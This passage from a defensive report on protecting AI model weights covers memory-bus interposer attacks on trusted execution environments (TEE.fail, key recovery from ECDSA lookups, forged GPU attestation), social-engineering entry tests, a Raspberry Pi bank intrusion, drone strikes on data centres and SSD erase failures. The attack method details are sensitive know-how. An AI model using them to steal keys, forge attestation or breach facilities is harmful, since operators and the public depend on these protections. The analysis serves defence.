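The WireTap researchers then extended their work to DDR5, publishing the result as TEE.fail in October 2025 and presenting it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. Chuang and colleagues built an interposer for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and parts from second-hand marketplaces. They recorded the traffic with outdated logic analysers (instruments that display digital signals) that the manufacturer had never intended for DDR5. To their knowledge, this was the first successful ciphertext attack on DDR5 servers.

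The researchers attacked Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 servers. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth-generation Xeon, fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. NVIDIA's DGX B200, the server in the contractor example, uses fifth-generation Xeons, but the researchers did not attack a DGX.

The attacker needs control of the operating system as well as an interposer. Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with two channels each, to enable its protections, and the researchers could watch only one of the 16 channels. They used the operating system to steer the data they wanted onto that channel, force it out of the cache and pace the protected program so that their recording could keep up. A thief with only hardware skills can't do this. But these protections are meant to work even when the operating system is hostile, so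 customers shouldn't have to trust it.

The attackers targeted the key that the machine's attestation depends on. On Intel servers, SGX and TDX (the newer feature, which protects a whole virtual machine) rely on the same enclave for attestation. It holds a key certified by Intel and uses it to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with this key can certify their own attestation keys.

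The recovery uses a known weakness of the signature method, ECDSA. For every signature, the signer picks a fresh secret number k. The published signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

where z is a digest of the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. An observer who learns k can rearrange this to get the private key:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod n

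So k has to stay secret as well. To save time, the program precomputes a small table of multiples of a point on the curve. It then goes through k a few bits at a time and looks up the matching entry at each step. With four bits per step, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 steps. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the encrypted entries. At each step they matched the ciphertext on the wire to an entry, which gave them the next few bits of k. They needed only one signature to recover the key.

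Programmers write "constant-time" code, which takes equally long whatever the key is, to keep lookups from leaking secrets through timing. It doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker reads the encrypted values themselves. On the AMD server, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran constant-time code inside a protected virtual machine with ciphertext hiding available.

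### What a stolen attestation key is good for

The Intel machines had "UpToDate" status, which shows remote customers that a server has all current security fixes. With the extracted key, Chuang and colleagues could use any computer to sign any report and have it pass as genuine. They tried this on real services, mostly in cryptocurrency. BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month for users of the Ethereum blockchain, relies on TDX to prevent its operators from cheating. A malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected.

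The researchers attacked another network, Secret, without an attestation key. All of Secret's validators share one master key, which each keeps inside an enclave. They read a node's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key. Protecting the attestation enclave better would therefore not have prevented the attack.

In the result most relevant to AI, Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from an NVIDIA accelerator in another computer as if it came from their own. With it, they ran two applications, a notebook tool for programmers and a chat interface for a language model, without any protection, and both still passed NVIDIA's attestation. They did not have to break the accelerator, because its protection depends on the host's. If an attacker can falsify the host's attestation, a customer has no good way to tell whether the accelerator in the report is the one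 doing the work. SecurityWeek also describes the stolen host keys as the means of compromising NVIDIA's confidential computing.

If a laboratory's server releases a model's key to any machine that passes attestation, a thief might steal the model without going near the laboratory. The thief could run an interposer attack on a server they own, forge an attestation report that appears to come from a protected machine, and use it to get the key to the weights from the laboratory's server. Forged reports also matter for remote wipes, since a node could use one to appear to be running software that it isn't.

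The results also bear on RAND's 2024 judgement that probably only large organisations could defeat protected hardware. RAND had in mind attacks on the chip itself, whereas an interposer targets the wires outside it, and a few university researchers carried out such an attack with $1,000 of parts. The judgement now looks too optimistic for servers whose protection ends at the edge of the processor, though it may still hold for chips built to resist tampering. The researchers also had years of training and had to reverse-engineer how Intel spreads addresses across memory modules, but anyone who repeats the attack can start from what they published.

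### What the accelerator's own protection covers

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100, the generation before Blackwell. In this mode, the host's protected virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they send each other, and the GPU blocks the rest of the host from its memory. This prevents the attack that Zhu and colleagues used, because someone who taps the PCIe link now records ciphertext.

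The H100 does not encrypt its memory, including the model weights stored there. An attacker can't fit the usual kind of interposer, because the memory has no slot and sits inside the chip's package. Reading it would require opening the package or probing inside it, which is closer to the attacks RAND had in mind. NVIDIA's design relies on the difficulty of that physical work rather than on cryptography, which falls short of what the SL5 draft specifies for accelerators.

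The three interposer attacks read the host's memory and did not touch an accelerator's. The host still handles keys, loads the model and handles attestation for the accelerator. Keys are the easier target there. Weights are less predictable, so a simple dictionary works badly on them, but that offers limited protection. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by analyzing ciphertext.

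An attacker may not need to open the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to use software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation key of AMD's older Milan processors. The researchers exploited a flaw in how the chip's security processor decrypts firmware to run their own code on it. They then read the secret from the chip's fuses, which store permanent values set by the manufacturer and had weak access controls. Stealing the root secret is worse than stealing a key, because the thief can use it to calculate the key of a fully updated machine, and the owner has no obvious way to replace a value fixed in the chip.

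The same researchers observe that memory attacks generally require less of the attacker than fault injection, which means disturbing a chip to cause an error the attacker can exploit. They classify TEE.fail as a memory attack.

### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of its product. Intel had already said the same about WireTap and Battering RAM. It declined to assign them a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and kept this position after TEE.fail.

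The vendors have a reasonable case, since both had published these limits years earlier, Intel in a 2021 paper and AMD in its description of SEV-SNP. Chuang and colleagues agree that these server features were meant for data centres whose operators provide the physical security. Customers who use them in strangers' basements, as some blockchain networks do, have little basis for saying Intel misled them. Intel advises anyone relying on a remote machine to understand how well its site is protected.

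The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he concedes that the attacks need physical access but argues that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He says the technology is meant to separate whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it, so that a cloud provider, which has physical access to all of its servers, can't see what its customers compute.

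Trusted execution environments still make attacks much harder for a remote administrator with full control of the software, and for a hacker who steals that administrator's password. They don't reliably stop a technician who can open the server and has help from someone who controls its operating system. Both sides of the argument over whether a provider's employees count as insiders are therefore right, but about different employees. A laboratory can cite a trusted execution environment as protection against the administrator, but it needs guards, escorts or its own building to protect against the technician.

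A fix for existing machines looks unlikely. Intel told Chuang and colleagues, who expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future, that it cannot change the memory encryption of current processors with an update. Intel's fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 chips can check the integrity of memory, which can help against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM, but doesn't change the deterministic encryption on which WireTap and TEE.fail depend. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

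### Proving who manages a machine

If the server can't resist someone who opens it, a customer may at least want to know that it is in a building where strangers can't reach it. Ordinary attestation doesn't show this, because a genuine, fully updated processor produces the same kind of report whether it has been stolen or is in a guarded data centre.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, adds a certificate from the organisation that runs the machine. Every current server processor of this kind has a unique chip ID. The organisation reads this ID from data that the processor's maker has signed, and issues a certificate for it. When a customer asks the machine for an attestation report, they check the report as usual, then compare its chip ID with the one in the certificate. If a thief sends a genuine report from their own server together with a certificate copied from a cloud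 provider, the two chip IDs don't match and the customer rejects the machine.

This defence works even if the thief has used an interposer to extract the attestation key from their own server. The processor's maker has tied that key to the chip it came from, so a report forged with the key can still be traced to the thief's chip. The organisation can also withdraw a machine's certificate when it sells or scraps the machine, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

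Sakurai built a prototype and ran each measurement at least 200 times. The extra check added about 5.2 milliseconds, or 36 percent, to ordinary verification on a cloud machine with Intel's TDX. On SGX it added about 5.5 milliseconds, but this was only 4.5 percent because ordinary verification there involved a call to a remote service. Registering a machine took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds. These delays are clearly too short to be an obstacle. The tests on Arm's version used an emulator because no production hardware existed yet. Sakurai leaves deployment at a real organisation to future work.

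There are several other schemes, and they differ mainly in who vouches for the machine:

| Scheme | Who vouches | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD and a registered cloud provider | Replaces the chip's own signing key with one tied to the provider | AMD processors only; apparently meant for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Owner signs a certificate for the machine's identifier | Intel processors only |
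| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider | Links the report to a TPM that the provider has certified | Needs a TPM; roughly 300 to 550 ms per TPM report |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Shared public registry of chip IDs and locations | Costly registration and majority votes |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Organisation signs a certificate for the chip ID | Trust in the organisation's own physical security |

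*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) introduces Data Center Execution Assurance. The Proof of Cloud Alliance is a separate effort to run a registry of machines. Of the schemes in the table, only the Alliance's makes a serious attempt to check a machine's location. Before the Alliance lists a machine, members may inspect it in person or attach a tamper-evident radio tag. The other schemes establish who manages or certifies a machine, and leave the customer to infer that it is somewhere safe.

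### What these proofs assume about the site

Sakurai's threat model leaves out attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines through poor management or supply-chain tampering. Suppose the contractor who spent twenty minutes beside a DGX had used the time to extract its attestation key. The chip would be on the organisation's list and its certificate would be valid, so the contractor could forge reports on a computer at home that would pass both the ordinary check and the new one. The organisation could revoke the certificate, but only once it suspected an attack.

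Attestation keys change whenever the processor's security firmware is updated, so a stolen key should eventually look out of date. Operators therefore have a reason to update promptly after an unexplained visit, and customers have a reason to refuse reports from machines with outdated firmware. Updating would not help against the theft of a root secret, as on AMD's Milan chips.

A supplier, courier or previous owner might have extracted a key before the organisation registered the chip. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset the relevant platform data when they deploy a server, using a facility that Intel provides, and hopes that future processors will also let owners reset the identifier.

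The prototype covers four trusted execution environments, all on host processors, and a certificate for the host does not establish where the accelerator is. This limit matters more for AI than for the blockchain services that first adopted these ideas. TEE Anchor would have caught Chuang and colleagues' use of a borrowed NVIDIA attestation, because the host's chip ID would have been missing from the list. However, a dishonest operator with a listed host could still try something similar.

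These schemes also require customers to trust their cloud provider again, which confidential computing was meant to make unnecessary. Customers have to take the provider's word that its doors are secure and its guards and technicians reliable. A laboratory that runs its own data centre loses nothing, because it has to trust its own site anyway, and it gains protection against an outsider's machine posing as one of its own. A laboratory that rents its accelerators gains the same protection against outsiders but very little against the provider.

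### Three minutes and forty-five

An intruder has to finish before the guards arrive. Schneier quotes a press description of TEE.fail as a "three-minute attack", which would be over within the SL5 draft's five-minute response time. WireTap takes 45 minutes, so guards would interrupt it even under the draft's slower limit of 15 minutes.

Neither comparison is fair, because the figures cover different work. The 45 minutes ended with the extraction of a key. Schneier doesn't explain what the three minutes include, but they can hardly include every step. The intruder has to get into the building, find the right server, open it and fit the interposer, which normally means switching the server off. A server with 2 TB of memory may then take several minutes just to restart. The intruder also needs control of the operating system, through an earlier hack or a colleague inside, and somewhere to put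 a logic analyser. Three minutes is more plausible as the time for the recording, or for fitting a device prepared in advance.

The defender's response time is also an incomplete measure, because it is counted from when an alarm goes off and so depends on sensors noticing the intruder. It doesn't apply to a thief who attacks a server they own, or to a part that a supplier altered before delivery. But the operator may get a warning that door sensors don't provide, because a node drops out of the cluster when it is shut down to have its memory modules changed. Staff who treat every unexplained shutdown as a possible break-in could send someone to look before the machine is back up.

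Technicians are the hardest case to guard against because they have a legitimate reason to open servers. Replacing a faulty memory module involves much the same steps as fitting an interposer. In both cases, the technician shuts down the node, opens it, removes a module and puts something back in the slot. No alarm goes off, and the shutdown is logged as maintenance. The SL5 draft's escort would be present, but would have to know what a normal memory module looks like to notice the interposer.

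## Recorded break-ins, thefts and strikes, and staged tests of entry controls

Locks and badge readers depend on people as much as escorts do, because someone has to close the door and refuse to open it for strangers. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands measured how well people do this in ordinary offices by having students try to steal laptops from staff.

### Students sent to take laptops

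*Stealing for science* (2012), the university's own account of the experiment, describes how Trajce Dimkov, a doctoral researcher, lent laptops to thirty randomly selected staff members on the pretext of a user survey. He asked them to keep the laptops chained to their desks, lock the door when they left the room and set a password. He then asked students to steal the laptops for course credit. The university's security staff knew in advance, so that nobody would be jailed.

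The students succeeded in thirty of sixty attempts. The university also says that they stole thirty laptops, as many as Dimkov lent out, so it seems they eventually got all of them. If so, the success rate of one in two understates the danger to any single laptop, because a thief who can walk away from a failed attempt and come back another day will probably get in.

Some staff forgot to lock the door. In other cases the students persuaded a cleaner or caretaker to open it. Some posed as technicians, and others claimed they had left their laptop in a supervisor's office and urgently needed it for an assignment. In the university's account, nobody picked a lock or broke a window. Dimkov explains that staff opened doors because people like to be helpful. The password did nothing to prevent a theft and could only protect the data afterwards, much like the encryption on a server's drives.

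*Alignment of Organizational Security Policies*, Dimkov's 2012 doctoral thesis, reports more than 30 tests over three years at two Dutch universities. The different totals probably reflect several attempts within one test. The thesis also uses two years of records of real laptop thefts at the same universities, because students with permission to steal may not behave like thieves.

Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel (2010), in *Laptop theft*, combined theft records with staged tests. They concluded that surveillance cameras and access control played a limited role, and that employees' security awareness did the most to prevent theft. A camera that nobody is watching mostly helps after a theft, and an electronic lock doesn't help once someone with a valid pass holds the door open.

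Tests like these can do harm because they work by deceiving colleagues. In *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering*, Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010) warn that a badly run test can upset employees, violate their privacy and damage their trust in the organisation, and may even lead to lawsuits. They proposed two less harmful ways of running tests and validated them over two years. AI companies would have to take these harms seriously, since the experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures that hurt workplace culture.

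Dimkov also tried to find the gaps without deceiving anyone. He built a prototype tool that takes a map of the building and information about the staff, rules, locks and security codes, and generates ways in which someone could steal a laptop. It is meant to find routes that pass through doors, computers and staff rules, which can go unnoticed because organisations usually manage the three separately. The same problem arises at a server site if the network team limits who may log in to a management controller while the facilities team gives a cleaning company a master key. The completed model would be a sensitive document, but Dimkov compares the tool itself to a navigation system, which is useless to a criminal who doesn't have the map.

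### Asking for the key

*The persuasion and security awareness experiment* describes a test in which 31 "offenders" visited 118 employees in their offices and followed a script to ask for their office keys. Half of the offenders used authority to persuade people. Before the visits, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the employees an intervention meant to make such requests less successful.

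Jan-Willem Bullee studied the effect of fraud warnings in his doctoral research at Twente. According to the University of Twente (2017), 37 percent of the people who had received information about spotting fraud gave away their keys, compared with 59 percent of the others. When asked to install software, 17 percent of the informed group complied, compared with 40 percent of the others. The effect faded if too much time passed before the attack, so Bullee recommends repeating the warning.

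The warning helped a lot, but more than a third of the people who received it still gave a stranger their key. If everyone decided independently, a stranger who asked three warned employees would get at least one key about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 93 percent for three unwarned employees. In a real office, the first person to refuse might alert the others. To benefit from that, an organisation has to make it easy to report a suspicious visitor and teach people to report as well as refuse.

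The software result matters for command hardware because an administrator who installs a program at a visitor's request may hand over control of the whole cluster.

### How much of this applies to a guarded site

The one-in-two success rate at Twente is not a good estimate of the chance of breaking into a data centre. Universities let hundreds of outsiders walk around every day, and Dimkov and his co-authors chose them partly for that reason. A data centre has guards, expects few visitors and can check each of them against a list. The students also knew that the security staff would not have them arrested, so they could try things a real burglar would be afraid to try.

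However, the thieves were students doing coursework, who would fall in or near the lowest of RAND's five classes of attacker. A professional could forge a work order, learn the shift manager's name and arrive when a repair was due. Posing as a technician would probably carry over best to data centres, because real technicians visit constantly and turning them away delays repairs.

Companies also hire professionals to try to get in. Bureau Veritas' *What is social engineering and what can you do about it?* quotes a tester called Jellema on a job at a museum, which is more like a data centre than a university office is. He put his foot in a door that someone had opened with a pass, and reached the corridor that led to the restoration studio. There he saw a camera and a guard booth, and hid in a toilet cubicle for ten minutes. The guards eventually intercepted him and kept him in sight, which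 he says is exactly what they should do.

This is one anecdote from a company that sells such services, so it can't show how often guards succeed, but it illustrates why the SL5 draft has several barriers. The pass-operated door failed in much the same way as the doors at Twente, and the guards behind it succeeded. Two interlocking doors at the entrance would have made the foot in the door much less useful.

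RAND's SL3 calls for tests of physical entry, so an AI company that follows it should have its own results. The company also has good reason to keep them secret, because a useful report would list the ways to get in. An audit that only checks that the controls exist is not a substitute for these tests. The Twente offices had locks, chains and written instructions, and might have passed such an audit.

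### A small computer on a bank's network

In July 2025, the cybersecurity company Group-IB described an attack on a bank by a financially motivated group that researchers call UNC2891. The attackers connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, to the network switch that served a cash machine. The device had a 4G modem, so they could control it over the mobile phone network. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it was unclear how they had got physical access.

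The Raspberry Pi was already inside the bank's network and had its own connection to the outside, so its traffic bypassed the firewall between that network and the internet. Through the device, the attackers reached the bank's network monitoring server, which could connect to almost every server in the data centre. They also got into the mail server, which had a direct internet connection.

The attackers planned to install software on the server that handles cash machine transactions. It would have manipulated the responses of a hardware security module, a device that protects cryptographic keys, and forged approvals for withdrawals. Investigators disrupted the campaign before the attackers got that far. The bank's systems would have kept receiving normal-looking answers from a component they trusted, similar to the false reports that make remote wipes unreliable.

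Group-IB's investigators saw the monitoring server sending a signal every 600 seconds, but their standard tools couldn't identify the program responsible. They recorded the server's connections every second for ten minutes and then captured its memory, which revealed a malicious program with the name of an ordinary Linux component. The attackers had used a little-known Linux feature to hide it from the list of running programs, a technique that public threat reports had not documented before.

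After the bank found and removed the Raspberry Pi, the attackers still had access through the mail server. Anyone who finds a planted device in a server hall should therefore assume that attackers have already used it to reach other machines. The contractor who spent twenty minutes beside a DGX could have plugged something into the switch next to it instead of touching the DGX. Wiping the DGX would then not help, and the operator would have to investigate every machine the switch could reach.

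The monitoring server is an example of command hardware, and it was useful to the attackers because its job was to communicate with everything. An AI cluster needs similar servers to monitor thousands of nodes. Dividing the cluster's network into parts, each with its own monitoring, would limit how far an intruder could get from one part.

A 4G modem also gets around a cap on outgoing data if the cap only applies to the site's official connections. At an assumed upload speed of 20 megabits a second, copying 1,000 GB of weights would take between four and five days, but nobody would need to return to the building. The SL5 draft addresses this directly with radio shielding and bans on wireless devices, and the sweeps that RAND recommends from SL3 upwards might find the device before the copying finished. Group-IB also advises physically securing switch ports, which is much cheaper.

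The group seems persistent. Group-IB's longer report, *UNC2891* (2025), covers cases at one Indonesian bank in February 2022, a second bank in November 2023, and the first bank again in July 2024.

### Stolen servers, insiders and weights

A thief may want an accelerator for the hardware itself and not care about the model. *Data Center Security* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that data centres hold advanced chips that US export controls try to keep from adversaries, which gives buyers a reason to pay for stolen ones. If the thief takes a whole node and the owner has not secured the keys to its drives, the buyer also gets any model weights in the cache.

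The Twente records cover laptops, and laptop theft rates are a poor guide to server theft. A missing laptop may go unnoticed for a weekend, while a missing node disappears from the cluster's monitoring at once and leaves a gap in the rack. A missing cache drive looks like a broken one in the fault report, so staff who replace failed drives need to confirm that the old one is still there.

Insiders have better opportunities than the students had. In colocation, several companies rent racks in the same building. Drudge Retort's *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, an excerpt from a longer article, reports that colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centres and about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American company could be training a model inches from a Chinese tenant, and short-term local contractors often do the maintenance. A tenant or technician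 with regular access could plant surveillance equipment or swap a part for an altered one.

The excerpt argues that tenants and technicians have the opportunity to do this, but it describes no case of one doing so. It mentions that US officials shut down a Chinese-owned facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming in 2024, but they did so because they feared surveillance, not because they had found it.

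None of the cases above is a theft of model weights. The students took laptops that Dimkov had lent out for the purpose, and the bank's attackers wanted cash. These cases can't show whether anyone has ever carried a model out of a building. A search of public reports would be a weak test, because RAND's national security experts said that most of the state operations they knew of had never become public. The evidence that weights could be stolen by hand comes from the laboratory attacks, the expert ratings, and the cases of people getting into offices and banks.

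### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

Attacks that damage data centres are much better documented. In early March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. They hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain, according to WilmerHale. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from fire suppression.

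Drone strikes on data centres affected banking, aviation, logistics and stock trading (Jain, 2026, *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield*). Millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi reportedly could not pay for taxis, order food or open their banking apps. Drones struck Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in April (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*).

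On 15 September, about six months after the first strikes, Amazon told customers that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" at some of the sites. *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, an October 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article by the national security analyst Connor Martin, says this applied to data customers had kept only at two of the damaged facilities. Amazon said that most customers had resumed work in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach.

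Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. Customers who spread their data over several zones expect it to survive the loss of one. Tangermann quotes Amazon admitting that the damage spanned several zones and exceeded what it had designed its regional services to withstand. A second copy in the same region protects well against a fire or a power cut but may not help in a war, when the same attacker can reach every zone.

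Tangermann's headline says that the strikes are deleting data, but Amazon said only that it couldn't restore access. Some drives in a damaged building may still be readable, which matters to an owner worried mainly about theft. A strike that cuts the power and the network also prevents a remote wipe, at a time when the walls may be open and rescue crews are coming and going. An owner of model weights would have to rely on having encrypted the drives beforehand and stored the keys elsewhere.

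### Strikes in Ukraine and Russia

On 23 September 2026, a Russian attack destroyed the hosting company MiroHost's data centre in Kyiv. *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian translation of Chris Stokel-Walker's article for *Scientific American*, includes an interview with the company's president, Oleksandr Olshansky. The employees were in a shelter elsewhere. Only about one customer in twenty was affected, because MiroHost had already reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to replace its Ukrainian equipment.

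Ukraine struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in October. Police1's *Protecting America’s data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* cites a Reuters report that a drone strike on 8 October started a fire and halted operations at the Sasovo site, which housed two of Yandex's AI supercomputers. Other strikes reportedly affected sites in the Kaluga and Vladimir regions. Martin describes the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukraine's data centres, and says they made it harder for people across Russia to send emails, make payments and navigate cities. Within about a week, Ukraine also hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

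According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the three data centres contained all three of Yandex's supercomputers, which run on NVIDIA A100 accelerators. Russia can't easily replace these US-designed chips. If Yandex kept copies of its models elsewhere, it can recover the weights, but it still needs accelerators to run them. MiroHost could rent replacement capacity in neighbouring countries because web hosting runs on ordinary servers, but a company under chip sanctions has fewer sources of replacement capacity.

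Martin expects the strikes to set back Russian AI but to make very little difference to the global race, since Russia may be three to five years behind the United States and China. The strikes therefore don't test Thiergart's argument that lost time could be decisive between nearly tied developers. They show that a state is willing to hit sites that house AI supercomputers, even if it also had other reasons for choosing them.

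### What stops a drone and what stops an intruder

Martin told Stokel-Walker that most security standards for data centres focus on restricting physical access, and that protecting a site against drones or missiles is a completely different challenge. Security consultant John Bekisz made a similar point in March, in an interview for *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026). He said missiles had not been the top priority, though operators had long worried about car bombs and smuggled explosives.

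Peter Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, told Stokel-Walker that operators can put protective screens around exposed equipment such as generators and ventilation units, and hang nets or screens that hinder reconnaissance from the air. These measures address a real weakness, because an attacker can stop the servers without hitting them. Martin's article for the Council lists the integrated nature of a data centre's systems among the things that make it vulnerable, along with its size and fixed location. Amazon's sites suffered structural damage and lost power, and water did further damage.

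| Protection | Against an intruder | Against a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, badges, interlocking doors, escorts | Main defence | No effect |
| Fences and vehicle barriers | Delay people, keep car bombs at a distance | No effect |
| Screens around generators and ventilation units | Little | May limit the damage |
| Overhead nets or screens | Little | Hinder reconnaissance |
| Radar, cameras and radio sensors | Cameras may help | Give warning but don't stop the drone |
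| Underground bunker | Probably fewer ways in | Strong, but slow and expensive to build |
| Copies in another region | None, and each copy needs guarding | Save the data but not the hardware |

Operators can spot a drone more easily than they can stop it. Stokel-Walker explains that aviation law usually forbids them to jam a drone's signals or shoot it down without official permission, and that some newer drones don't transmit control signals. Operators depend on the state for air defence, though they can hire more guards themselves.

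Building underground would help against both kinds of attacker. A bunker company told Jones that underground construction costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as building above ground. That comes to about $200 million for an average-sized data centre, before servers, power and cooling. Construction would take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. A company that spends billions on AI might accept the expense, but probably not the delay. Maintenance and expansion would also be harder, and few companies are building underground.

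Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. This is good advice for most data, and both MiroHost's experience and Amazon's support it. For model weights, however, every copy is another target for theft, and every site that holds one needs the same guards, vetting and sweeps as the first. If a developer stores its weights in three regions, they are about as secure against theft as they are in the least secure region.

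Encryption reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. The developer can store encrypted copies in several places and keep the keys separate, so that a stolen copy is useless to the thief. But a strike could then destroy the keys instead. RAND's SL5 bans backup keys, which helps with deliberate erasure but would make an accidental loss of the keys permanent. A developer following that policy has to decide whether theft or a missile strike is the greater risk, and the answer may differ between Virginia and Abu Dhabi.

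Other proposals involve public authorities. Rajic (2026), in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, published by the US think tank CSIS, calls on policymakers to consider protecting the physical infrastructure behind the internet. Police1 argues more specifically for involving local police, who would answer an emergency call first but may know nothing about the site. It suggests an exercise that combines a credible threat with an unexplained outage, to find out who can authorize emergency access and who knows which services have failed. This would help more against intruders than against drones, and it fits the idea of treating an unexplained node shutdown as a possible break-in.

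### Which incidents become public

Doug Madory, an internet analyst at Infoblox, told Stokel-Walker that 2026 would be the first year in which drone strikes that destroy data centres become commonplace. His claim is easy to check because such strikes are hard to hide. Olshansky saw a column of black smoke as he drove up to his building. Amazon had to explain to customers why their services were down, and journalists could compare its statements with what had happened.

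Thefts of hardware are less visible, because the owner normally knows that something is missing but may prefer to tell only the police and the insurer. Tampering is even less visible, because the owner may not know about it either. The bank in Group-IB's case had monitoring and professional investigators, but their standard tools still missed the hidden program. If a server with an altered component otherwise works normally, nobody has a reason to inspect it.

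A list of public incidents will therefore show much more destruction than tampering, whatever their true frequencies. Tampering may still be rare. The Indonesian banks and the Twente offices show that attackers can get to equipment or persuade staff, but few attackers have both the access and the skill to alter a server's hardware without breaking it. The reporting rules that IAPS proposed for AI data centres would reveal more thefts and planted devices, but only those the operator has discovered.

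An operator can measure how much its staff would miss. Dimkov did this by lending out laptops and counting how many attempts to steal them succeeded. At a data centre, a trusted team could attach a harmless device to a switch, or leave an unfamiliar part in a server that is due for maintenance, and record how many days pass before somebody reports it.

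## Laboratory tests of whether erase commands remove the data

An operator can test an erase command by writing recognisable data to a drive, running the command, and checking whether the data is still there. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego tested solid-state drives this way in 2011 and found data on several that should have been blank. Those drives are long out of date, but the property of flash memory that let old data survive also applies to the drives in a DGX B200.

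### Three ways to erase a drive

To overwrite a drive, the host uses ordinary write commands to write new data to every address it can reach. This works well on magnetic hard disks, where the new data lands on the same physical spot as the old. Wei, Grupp and colleagues wrote in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011) that they knew of no public demonstration of bulk data recovery from an overwritten hard disk.

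Drives also have built-in erase commands. The host sends one instruction, and the drive's firmware carries out the erase. This should be more thorough, because the manufacturer knows everywhere the drive stores data, including places the host can't reach. NVIDIA's procedure for deleting data from a DGX relies on such a command.

In a cryptographic erase, the drive or the operator destroys the encryption key, and the encrypted data stays on the drive but is unreadable. This is by far the fastest of the three methods, because the key is tiny whatever the drive's size. One drive in the 2011 study finished in less than a second.

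### Why overwriting misses data on flash

A flash chip stores data in pages, which are grouped into blocks. Writing to a page can only change ones to zeros. To get the ones back, the drive has to erase the whole block, which may hold hundreds of other pages still in use, so it can't replace a page in place. When the host overwrites a file, the drive's controller writes the new version to an empty page elsewhere and updates its internal map. The old version stays on the chip, but the host no longer has an address for it.

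The controller also makes copies on its own. It moves data around so that all blocks wear out at about the same rate, and it frees up space by copying the valid pages from several partly used blocks into a fresh one. The drive holds the same data twice until the controller erases the original blocks. This can take a while because, according to Ahn and Lee (2019) in *Schemes for Privacy Data Destruction in a NAND Flash Memory*, manufacturers try to delay erases, which wear the blocks and use a lot of power. An operating system can use the TRIM command to mark data as no longer needed, but Ahn and Lee (2022), in *Security of IoT Device*, expect manufacturers to make the resulting erases infrequent for the same reason.

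Wei and colleagues wrote 1,000 small files to a drive, took it apart and found up to 16 old copies of some of them. The drives they tested had 6 to 25 percent more flash than advertised, which the controller used as spare space. If the same range held for the 30 TB cache of a DGX B200, the spare space would be 1.8 to 7.5 TB. A whole copy of a 1 TB model could fit there, and the host cannot address that space.

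Reading leftover data off the chips isn't especially hard if the drive doesn't encrypt it. The researchers' equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200 and need only moderate skill.

### Twelve drives, taken apart

To test an erase method, Wei and colleagues first filled a drive several times over with a recognisable pattern, so that it would reach as much of the spare space as possible. Each piece of the pattern was 88 bytes long and had its own serial number and checksum. They then ran the erase, dismantled the drive and read the flash chips without going through the controller. They could tell which round of writing any surviving piece came from.

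They tried the drives' built-in erase command on 12 different drives:

| Drives | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | Did not support the command (three were USB devices) |
| 1 | Reported success, but all the data remained |
| 2 | Erased only the first address unless the firmware had recently been reset, and correctly reported a failure |
| 1 | Encrypted its data, so the researchers could not tell whether it had destroyed the key |
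| 4 | Counted as successful |

Three of the seven drives that Wei and colleagues counted as checkable failed. The worst of these reported success, but its file system still opened normally afterwards. The four successes are also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere lists three of those drives as encrypting. An encrypting drive's chips would show no recognisable pattern whether or not the erase had worked, so if that list is right, only one drive clearly passed.

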